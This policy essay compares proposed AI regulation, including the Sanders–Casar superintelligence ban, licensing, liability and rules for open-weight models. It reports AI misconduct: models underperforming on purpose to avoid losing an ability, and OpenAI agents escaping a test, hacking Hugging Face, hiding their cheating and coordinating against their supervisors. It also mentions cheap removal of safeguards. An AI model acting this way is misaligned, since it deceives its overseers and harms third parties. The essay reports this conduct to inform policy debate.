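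A developer that wants a low score has an incentive to test half-heartedly. The draft bill would therefore let inspectors run their own tests without the developer watching. Inspectors could also forbid the developer to keep the questions, which would make it harder to prepare a model for the next inspection. Under the rules on precautions, test results would be evidence of a material improvement but never conclusive, which is sensible given how uncertain the scores are.

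Models can also produce misleading scores on their own. Sobel cites a case in which OpenAI's models, looking for ways to cheat on a test the company was running, escaped from the test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to get the information they needed. Such cheating can make a model look better at the task than it is, though it also shows that the model is alarmingly good at hacking.

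A model may also do worse on purpose. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave several models an arithmetic test. Beforehand, the models could read a document saying that the developers would remove their arithmetic ability if they scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. The experiment was artificial, since the researchers had planted the document. But a threshold in a statute would create the same incentive, and it would probably appear in future models' training data.

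Regulators could uncover some hidden abilities by training a model further. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and two colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 2024). Further training on a few good examples was often enough to recover the ability without the password. A regulator could do the same only if it could retrain the developer's model, and the committee's list of gaps includes the lack of any legal power to demand access to models.

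## Licences and approval before development

Under a licensing system, development is illegal until a regulator permits it. The developer must prove that its model is safe, and the regulator can refuse a licence simply because the developer has not done so. Tests of dangerous abilities are so unreliable that a regulator that had to prove a model dangerous would often fail. A duty to report lets a company go ahead once it has told the government what it is doing, and the government must find a reason to stop it. A ban applies to every developer, however good their evidence of safety.

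Drug regulation shows how much prior approval can matter. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration, had no proof that the drug was harmful, but she kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. The company was still trying to satisfy her in late 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects.

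The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose a model shows no ability to help someone make a virus in any test, but the evaluators suspect it is concealing that ability. A prosecutor would struggle to convict the developer on that evidence, but a licensing authority could refuse permission.

### The incidents behind the American bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the fullest licensing proposal. Sanders and Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and, according to *Press Releases* from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, introduced it on 23 September. Its title refers to a permanent ban, but the pause and the licensing rules would affect AI companies first.

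The sponsors point to several incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026. The best known is the attack on Hugging Face, which Sobel also cites. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the hack to cheat on a test. They tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Bernie Sanders's Senate office says that the agents sent each other tens of thousands of messages, including "We should obey collective", and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

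Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked other companies in three incidents without its knowledge, and Meta reported a similar case. In August Casar led groups of House members who asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Both replied, but he said neither had been open enough. The sponsors also cite researchers' use of AI to create new viruses as a sign that someone could use it to make a biological weapon.

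All three companies had promised to stop or pause if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and the sponsors say none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. This is slightly unfair to OpenAI, which slowed the release of its Astra model in early August, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). But OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill.

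The incidents are good evidence that a company can lose control of its agents without noticing. They also show a weakness in reporting rules, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. They are weaker evidence for requiring approval before release, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, when a regulator might not yet have seen the model. Rules on training and internal testing would have been more useful.

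None of these incidents was about employment. Sanders has dealt with the economic side of AI in other bills, including one in June to create a public wealth fund from a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

### The pause and the three permissions

The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. Developers of advanced AI, defined as systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more (about the scale of GPT-4), would need the department's permission at three points. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that any company that builds or sells such systems would need a charter. Roll Call reports that developers would also have to submit a plan before starting work on a system and obtain final approval before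 releasing it to the public.

American banks already need charters, which let a regulator inspect them and, in serious cases, close them. Suppose a start-up wants to train a general model to advise doctors, using 2 × 10²⁵ operations. It would need a charter before it could operate. It would then have to submit its training plan and, after training, satisfy the department that the finished model was safe.

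The plan is the hardest of these to judge, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. But the planning stage is also the only point at which the department could prevent a dangerous model from being stolen or escaping during tests. Final approval matters most for an open-weight model, which the department could not recall after its release.

The department would also monitor the most advanced systems throughout their development and use. It would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Removing an ability may be much harder than finding it. To advise doctors about an outbreak, for example, the start-up's model would need information about how viruses spread, and some of that information might also help a terrorist.

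The pause on advanced AI could last for years, since it would end only when the department had a full staff and clear rules. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later but did not issue its main mortgage rules until January 2013. If the new department also took two and a half years, and the compute needed for a given level of ability kept falling by two-thirds a year, then by the end of the pause developers could match a 10²⁵ model without a licence, using about a fifteenth of the compute.

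The staffing condition could also cause disputes. Few government departments fill every post, so a court might have to decide what counts as fully staffed. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and even a president who disliked regulation would have an incentive to recruit regulators quickly to end it.

People who broke or evaded the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means a court dissolves the company. This would frighten executives more than a fine, but prosecutors might hesitate to ask for it. Thousands of employees lost their jobs when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its 2002 conviction, which the Supreme Court later overturned. Dissolving a company whose models ran in hospitals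 and banks would also hurt its customers.

### Matching people or exceeding them

The sponsors narrowed the definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. In their early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar proposed banning systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In the bill, as Stan describes it, a system has to exceed human performance in most domains or tasks to count as superintelligence.

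A second definition in both versions covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. In the summary, disempowerment included "undermining the U.S. government", a phrase broad enough to cover a very effective propaganda tool.

The change from matching people to beating them could determine whether a model is covered. GPT-5.4 won or tied 83% of its comparisons with professionals on GDPval. A prosecutor could have argued that it matched people across a broad range of work, so the early definition might have permanently banned a model that was already on sale. Under the bill, its developer could reply that tying with professionals doesn't count as beating them, and that even later models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees.

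The answer also depends on which people the system has to outperform. Most adults can't draft a legal brief or write a computer program, so a model might do better than the average person in most domains but still be worse than a specialist in each. Aguirre raises the same problem with the phrase "human-level AI", asking which humans and which capabilities it refers to.

Prosecutors could use companies' own publicity against them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on the day of Astra's release that it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in terms close to the bill's definition of superintelligence, so if Brockman was using the Charter's definition, a prosecutor could quote him.

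The table below gives rough judgements about each version. It compares the systems with skilled workers and leaves out the definition based on disempowering humanity.

| System | Ban in the early summary | Ban in the bill | Pause and licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No | No |
| Driverless lorry | No | No | No |
| Sora, a video generator | No | No | Probably |
| GPT-4 | Probably not | No | Yes |
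| GPT-5.4 | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Probably | Open to dispute | Yes |
| Future system equal to experts at most office work | Yes | No | Yes |
| Future system better than experts at most office work | Yes | Yes | Permanently banned |

The future system that matches experts but does not surpass them is the most important case for workers, because it could replace much of the workforce if it was cheaper than employing them. The early summary would have banned it permanently, but the bill would let the department license it once the developer had shown that it was safe.

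That is consistent with the sponsors' aim of keeping AI under control. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence as AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off. A system that did every job better than a person but stayed under human control would not fit that description, although the bill's wording would cover it.

An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, used a narrower definition. A system must have all the listed characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them (ETO AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). The characteristics are operating autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, matching or exceeding people in most domains, and potentially modifying itself to get around human control (Legisletter, *Artificial Intelligence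 Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). A highly capable system that could give advice but not act on its own would fall outside this definition.

The 2025 bill would set up a government testing programme and fine developers at least $1 million a day for not complying. A year of fines at the minimum rate would total $365 million, which a company investing tens of billions of dollars in AI could afford.

### What would remain legal

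Casar's assurance that the Sanders–Casar bill would not pause all AI holds for narrow medical systems. The licensing rules would not cover AlphaFold or the Swedish breast-screening software, since both are far below 10²⁵ operations. The assurance is much less convincing for general models, because the pause would stop developers from improving the kind of model that verified software and solved mathematical problems in 2026, even if the improvements were meant for medical research.

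Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the department to watch for. The discrepancy matters because current systems already show some of these characteristics. OpenAI's agents tried to conceal their cheating, and a coding agent can often edit the software that runs it.

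If the precursor rule also applied below 10²⁵ operations, it could cover specialised scientific models, including protein-design models that could also design toxins. An exemption for medicine would not solve this problem, because the same system could be both useful and dangerous.

Critics object to how much the bill might cover. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The criticism has force because the sponsors rely on what existing models have done to make their case. They could reply that they do want to restrict those models, and that a developer could keep one by removing the dangerous traits under supervision. But the bill would then apply to current as well as future technology, and its effect on today's products would depend on whether anyone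 can reliably train a model not to deceive people.

Gizmodo calls superintelligence a "nebulous term", and a definition backed by a 20-year prison sentence needs to be clearer than one in a campaign statement. Licensing reduces this problem because a developer who is unsure about a system can ask before building it. But the department would still need a standard for deciding, and a developer below the compute threshold might not know that it had to ask.

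### Aguirre's tiers

Aguirre would require approval before training only for systems that combined strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. Less dangerous systems would undergo most of their checks before release. The developer of a system strong in two of these properties would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm is below a level set by the authorities. A system strong in all three would also need guarantees that people could control it, including an off-switch that nobody could remove.

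The two schemes would often treat the same system differently. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the developer of a video generator trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would have to stop work during the pause and then obtain all three permissions. Aguirre's scheme would probably let the developer train it freely and report the compute. It would require approval before training an autonomous, general and highly intelligent agent with half the bill's threshold of compute, while the bill's licensing rules would not apply to that agent.

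Aguirre's tiers match the danger better but are harder to administer. A developer can calculate a training run's compute in advance, but it can only predict whether the model will be strongly general or autonomous. If it predicted wrongly, it would find out only after training that it had needed permission to start.

### How liability could favour tools

Liability could make companies prefer tools even if the law let them build something more dangerous. People who sue over an accident usually have to show that the company was careless or its product defective. Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems with all three properties, so victims would not have to show either. American courts already apply strict liability to activities such as blasting with explosives. Aguirre would also make liability joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the companies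 responsible.

The effect on a company's choice depends on how much it expects to pay:

expected payment = probability of harm × damages × share of cases that victims win

Suppose a company could earn $3 billion from an agent that works unsupervised, or $2 billion from a tool that waits for a person to approve each important step. The agent has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, and the tool has a 0.1% chance of causing the same damage. If victims can prove fault in one in five cases, the company expects to pay $400 million for the agent and $40 million for the tool. After those payments, it would expect to keep $2.6 billion from the agent and $1.96 billion from the tool, so it would sell the agent.

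Under strict liability, the victims of the agent would always win, and the expected payment would rise to $2 billion. The agent would be worth only $1 billion to the company. The tool would still be worth $1.96 billion, because Aguirre would leave it under ordinary liability. The company would therefore choose the tool, even though no law prohibited the agent. An insurer would charge the company for the risk before anyone was hurt.

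The scheme stops working when the damage is more than the company can pay. If the company in the example had assets of $50 billion, it could lose at most that much, so its expected payment for the agent would fall from $2 billion to $500 million and the agent would again be the better choice. Compulsory insurance would help with some large accidents, but no insurer could pay for a global pandemic, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Aguirre's proposal therefore also needs the licensing rules and caps.

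Liability would do little for a worker replaced by software, because losing a job to a machine is not normally a legal injury and the worker would have no claim against the developer. The scheme might save some jobs by accident, since somebody has to approve the tool's decisions. It would not discourage developers from building narrow systems that replace lorry drivers or translators, because those developers would face only ordinary liability.

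### Lost medicine and cautious regulators

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposed the bill on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. ITIF (2026) argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower families' costs, and that a ban would give up much of this because of mostly speculative dangers. It also argued that a ban would give China an advantage. It wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development.

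ITIF exaggerates when it describes the bill as "banning advances in artificial intelligence", because most narrow systems could keep improving. The summer's hacks also show that loss of control is not entirely speculative, though none came close to the catastrophes the sponsors fear. ITIF has a stronger argument about the losses from stopping general models. Its plan to make AI safer while developing it is less persuasive because OpenAI was slow to notice its escaped agents.

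Drug regulation also gives the critics some support. In 1962, partly because of thalidomide, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had since fallen by more than half, and he blamed the law. Others replied that many of the missing drugs would have been useless, and that fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too.

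Peltzman's argument would apply to a Department of AI even if his estimate was too high. Officials who approve a dangerous system can expect a public inquiry, but nobody can name the patients who would have lived if they had approved a system sooner, so officials will tend to refuse too often. Someone worried about extinction may welcome that caution, but it would mostly be wasted on a model whose worst likely failure is a bad insurance decision.

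### Small firms and large ones

Complying with a licence costs a small company proportionately more. If an application cost $10 million, it would take a tenth of annual revenue at a company with sales of $100 million, but a thousandth at one with sales of $10 billion. In April, the Free State Foundation (2026), which favours light regulation, made this objection to the licensing requirements in a different bill, from Senator Marsha Blackburn. It expected that established developers might cope but start-ups would fare much worse.

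The threshold of 10²⁵ operations would exempt most small developers for now. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed, that much computation costs about $14 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments. A well-funded start-up could afford this, and more will be able to as chips improve. The charter requirement for companies that sell advanced AI could affect far more firms, because many small businesses sell products built on a large company's model. Congress could exempt them by requiring a charter only from the model's developer.

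Large companies might also come to control the regulator. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, partly because it keeps out competitors. AI companies have given people some reason to suspect them of this, since Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. The department would also need staff who understood those models. Many would come from the companies it regulated and might hope to go back.

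The risks of licensing depend on its purpose. If the aim was to keep AI under control, the danger would be that a department friendly to AI companies approved unsafe models. If the aim was to prevent the concentration of power, the department could do harm even by enforcing the rules honestly, because every refusal would protect the companies that already had permission. This is awkward for sponsors who say they want to stop "AI oligarchs".

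The bill has some protection against regulatory capture. The ban on superintelligence would be in the statute, so officials could not waive it as a favour, and the pause would affect the largest developers most. Liability could be another safeguard, since injured people can sue a company even if the department approved its product.

### Support, alternatives and prospects

Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrict. In a statement reported by Fortune, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, warned that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that nobody should gamble on the outcome. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Both spoke about loss of control rather than jobs, and Scholz said he was not speaking for his employer.

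More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had already asked the American government in the summer to support an international effort to pace AI development. Many of them may also favour the bill, but their request was less specific and isn't evidence that they support a permanent ban or a pause in one country.

The Alliance for Secure AI also takes the danger seriously but did not endorse the bill, and Steinhauser's call for "a more measured approach" does not specify a domestic alternative. Earlier in September he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Casar said some people in the tech industry had objected to a compulsory American pause without such a deal. He replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

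Congress already had milder bills to consider. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Homeland Security secretary could order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm. Developers would not need permission to train a model, and an off-switch is little help during the two weeks before anyone notices that a system has escaped. Common Dreams reports that a weaker bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

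The Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and by early November Casar's office had announced no further step. Democrats won both houses in that month's elections, but the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", would also have to sign the bill, or Congress would need enough votes to override his veto.

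## Models that anyone can download

If a regulator withdrew OpenAI's licence, the company could switch off its servers and its customers would lose the model the same day. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model this way. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, notes that it is almost impossible to trace or destroy every copy once a developer has published the weights.

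A regulator would also have to consider how people might change the model after downloading it. They can train it for new tasks, connect it to software that makes it an agent, or remove its safeguards. Removing the safeguards from one leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). People can also run the model without anyone monitoring it for misuse.

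The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, publishes the weights of its GLM models. In October 2026, researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model used them to work out how to attack six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

### Who would hold the licence and who would pay

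A Chinese company could publish a general model, which a start-up in Ohio could train further to settle insurance claims. An insurer could then use the result in place of its claims staff. Someone else could remove the safeguards from another copy of the original model and use it to rob a bank.

The Chinese company is the obvious one to license, but it may have no American office and may have earned nothing from the start-up. If the law counted only the start-up's own computing, the start-up would probably need no licence. If it also counted the original training, the start-up might need a federal charter, even with only five employees.

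The Senate's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would cover both companies in some cases. It applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Legisletter, and the text on congress.wiki counts an open-source release as deployment. That text also treats anyone who "substantially modifies" a system as a developer, so whether the start-up counts as one would depend on what "substantially" means.

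Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At about $14 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, $5,000 buys about 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a four-hundredth of the threshold. A person could therefore remove a model's safeguards without coming near the threshold.

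The bank could sue the thief, who would probably be hard to find and unable to pay. Something similar may have happened in South Korea, where hackers broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. The House committee cites public reports that the hackers used an open-source hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Under joint and several liability, which Aguirre wants for the most dangerous systems, the banks could try to recover all their losses from DeepSeek, if a court could reach it.

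A developer that gives a model away has no sales revenue to offset that risk, so even a small expected payment would be a reason to keep the weights private. Developers would want the law to excuse them when their model made little difference to the harm. A bill that Rep. Trahan's office (2026) published in July appears to do something like this. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". The same bill lists unauthorised modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, but the developer of an open-weight model has usually authorised everyone to modify the weights.

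### The case for publishing

Companies that favour open models became much more vocal in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models for other developers. Axios had reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese models. Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compared open models to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. More than 270 companies and organisations eventually signed it, according to Microsoft. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models", Fortune reported.

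The letter also argues that closed models are not inherently safe, because "they can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). OpenAI's slowness to notice its escaped agents supports this. The signatories have money at stake, though. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run downloaded models. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign.

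Hugging Face said it could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed model had refused to help. Refusals meant to hinder attackers had hindered the victim. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, replies that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The episode is good evidence that defenders need capable models, but weaker evidence that everyone does, since a company could give vetted defenders a version that refuses less.

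Researchers have a longer-standing complaint about companies' control of AI models. In 2023 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness that called the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies' terms of use discourage independent safety testing, because researchers who look for dangerous behaviour may lose their accounts. Some research also requires a model's weights. Michaud and colleagues could cut parts out of a Llama model to study narrow AI only because Meta had published the weights.

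*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposed judging claims of danger by how much an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. It found that for most kinds of misuse there was too little evidence to tell. That was a reasonable criticism of the warnings in early 2024. The Firefox result is the sort of evidence the paper called for, but it doesn't show how much a closed model would have helped the same attacker.

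### From restriction to enclosure

Chris von Csefalvay (2026), in *The right to become more*, warns of "regulatory enclosure" in AI, where rules written in good faith leave a market open only to companies with enough money, computing power and lawyers. In the English enclosures, from the sixteenth century onwards, landowners fenced off common land, and villagers who had grazed animals there for free had to rent a field or work for wages. Delangue similarly warned that it would be a problem if AI belonged to only four or five giants, according to Begeek's *Pourquoi l’IA open source devient le vrai bras de fer* (2026).

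The argument is strongest if general AI becomes as important as its developers expect. Officials would sensibly license the companies with the largest safety teams and refuse to let anyone publish the weights. Everyone else would have to rent AI from a few companies, which could raise the price, forbid customers to build competing products or cut them off. Outsiders could not check whether the models were too dangerous to publish, because only the companies and the regulator would have them. The evidence for keeping the restriction would come largely from the companies that profited from it. Workers would suffer too, because employers could rent AI to replace them, but the workers could not own a copy and go into business with it.

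This objection is much stronger against licences than against a ban that binds everyone. If Aguirre's cap worked, OpenAI would not have the forbidden model either, so there would be no model to withhold from the public. People would still have to trust the government not to make an exception for itself.

People who use open-weight models also depend on the few organisations that can afford to train leading models, any of which can stop publishing them. The House committee says that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. People could keep the copies they had already downloaded, but those would soon be out of date.

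Von Csefalvay would punish conduct, such as fraud and reckless deployment, rather than restrict access to models. That would work for most ordinary misuse, but it would do little about an engineered pandemic, because the punishment would come too late.

### Which models to leave alone

Supporters of restrictions often reply that a compute threshold would exempt small developers. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would, but it would also exempt some of the best open models. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of several of these models and scores each on its index of general ability.

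| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵, a speculative figure | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

The Sanders–Casar pause would therefore cover GPT-4 but not the far more capable Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. One reason a more capable model can fall under the limit is that many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same training would have taken about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the model had used all its parameters for each token. Epoch AI gives no compute figures for the newest open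 models, and some may be over the limit.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a threshold based on ability. After the July letter, he said he had never advocated a ban on open weights and would not support one. He wants the government to test every model above a certain level before release, open or closed. A fair test would still treat the two differently. Since anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, testers would have to examine it without them, while a closed model could pass with its safeguards in place. The Sanders–Casar bill would have a similar effect because, according to its summary, it covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level.

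Some researchers would go further and keep the most capable general models closed from the start. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that the risks of publishing some future models might outweigh the benefits, and that developers could give researchers supervised access instead. Such access would allow much independent safety research, but developers would decide which researchers received it unless the law required them to provide it.

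An exemption for specialised open models would be easier to defend. Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's weights, and biologists can adapt the model without turning it into a system that could run a company. But in 2025 James Black and colleagues took the published DNA model Evo 2 and trained it on 110 viruses that infect humans, which its developers had left out of the original training data, and recovered some of the missing ability. The exemption would need to exclude models like Evo 2.

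### The European compromise

The European Union's AI Act requires less paperwork from developers of open models. They do not have to write the technical documentation that other developers of general-purpose models must supply to regulators and to companies building on the model. Foreign developers also do not have to appoint a representative in the EU. To qualify, a developer must license the model so that people can use, change and share it freely, and must publish its weights and information about how it is built and used. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

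Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence is not open if it forbids commercial use or requires very large users to ask permission. Meta's Llama licence would therefore probably not qualify, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. The new Chinese licences that the House committee describes would probably not qualify either.

Open models with "systemic risk" lose the exemption, but the Act does not forbid publishing them. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks, as developers of closed models with systemic risk must, which is difficult once other people have the weights. The Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but for an open model this would mainly stop new downloads from the official page. This compromise protects small developers fairly well, but publishing the dangerous models remains legal. The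 rules for general-purpose models mostly cover safety, transparency and copyright, and an open model can replace any number of workers without losing its exemption.

### How far open models trail

The best open model was about three months behind the best closed one on 3 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on a general index and found the first day a public closed model had matched it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

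Other methods give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026, and a gap of six to seven months for hacking in October. The UK AI Security Institute put the gap in hacking at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for earlier models. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

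The measured gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers of open models tune them more closely to questions they can see. All these figures compare released models, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones.

### American firms and Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, released a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). They were worried about security and dependence on China, and hardly at all about jobs. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open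 weight AI draws rebuke*, The Record, 2026). Companies choose the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough.

Airbnb's use of Alibaba's Qwen models shows how little a developer may know about the work its model does. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an assistant built on these models handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. If a support worker could handle 100 a day, that would be work for 800 people, though Airbnb might not have hired anyone to answer the simplest questions. The models run on servers in the United States, and according to the report, Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. A ban on buying Chinese AI would therefore not prevent this use.

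The chairs argue that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind, especially in hacking. Their main example is a Zhipu model that reportedly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete attacks, five months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months, which is only slightly longer. On either figure, withholding a dangerous model delays public access to similar hacking abilities by about half a year.

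Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and requiring an inventory of the AI inside a product. They also want an American programme to build competing open models. In September, Congress was already considering a bill to promote such models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Such a programme is almost the opposite of what Sanders and Casar want, since, if well funded, it would probably publish models that their department was supposed to license.

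### A ban in one country

If the United States stopped its companies from improving general models, foreign developers could publish better ones, and Americans could download them. The three-month gap does not predict how soon that would happen. The chairs say that much of China's apparent progress comes from copying the outputs of American models, so an American pause might slow Chinese developers too. If the chairs are wrong, an American employer might soon be able to download a better model than any American company could legally build.

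The government would have some control over the largest models because of the hardware needed to run them. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 14 H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes apiece, so most users would have to rent space in a data centre that officials could inspect. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

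A national ban would protect jobs better than it would keep AI under control. An employer that replaces its support staff has an address, accounts and former employees who may complain, so the government could enforce the ban against it wherever the model came from. Someone who downloads the same model to attack a power grid would ignore the ban, and might live in a country without one.

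## Restrictions that turn on job losses

A legislator who mainly wanted to protect jobs could regulate employers rather than developers. California has adopted modest rules of this kind, and New York's legislature has passed its own bill. In Congress, the boldest measure that mentions job losses would instead stop data centre construction until other laws protected workers.

### A halt to new data centres

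The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March as S. 4214, would ban building or upgrading AI data centres. Existing centres could keep running, so an employer that already used AI to answer its phones could keep doing so.

A site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can each receive at least 20 kilowatts. An H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 20 megawatts would power about 14,000 of them. At 40% of their top speed, these chips could train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about six weeks.

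The power test isn't limited to AI. El Capitan, a government supercomputer in California that simulates nuclear weapons, draws about 30 megawatts and has liquid cooling, so on a plain reading its operators could not upgrade it. Neither test depends on what a model is for, so a hospital group would get no exemption for a large new centre to read scans. Small scientific models could still run in existing centres, but their developers would compete with everyone else for space. Employers hoping to save on wages might well outbid university biologists, and the halt would then hurt narrower tools more than labour-replacing systems.

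The halt would end only when Congress passed laws that expressly lifted it and met a list of conditions. The laws would have to require government approval of AI products before their release, include policies "to prevent job displacement due to artificial intelligence", and make AI companies share their wealth with the public. They would also have to let local communities reject data centres, and bar the centres from raising consumers' electricity bills or receiving subsidies.

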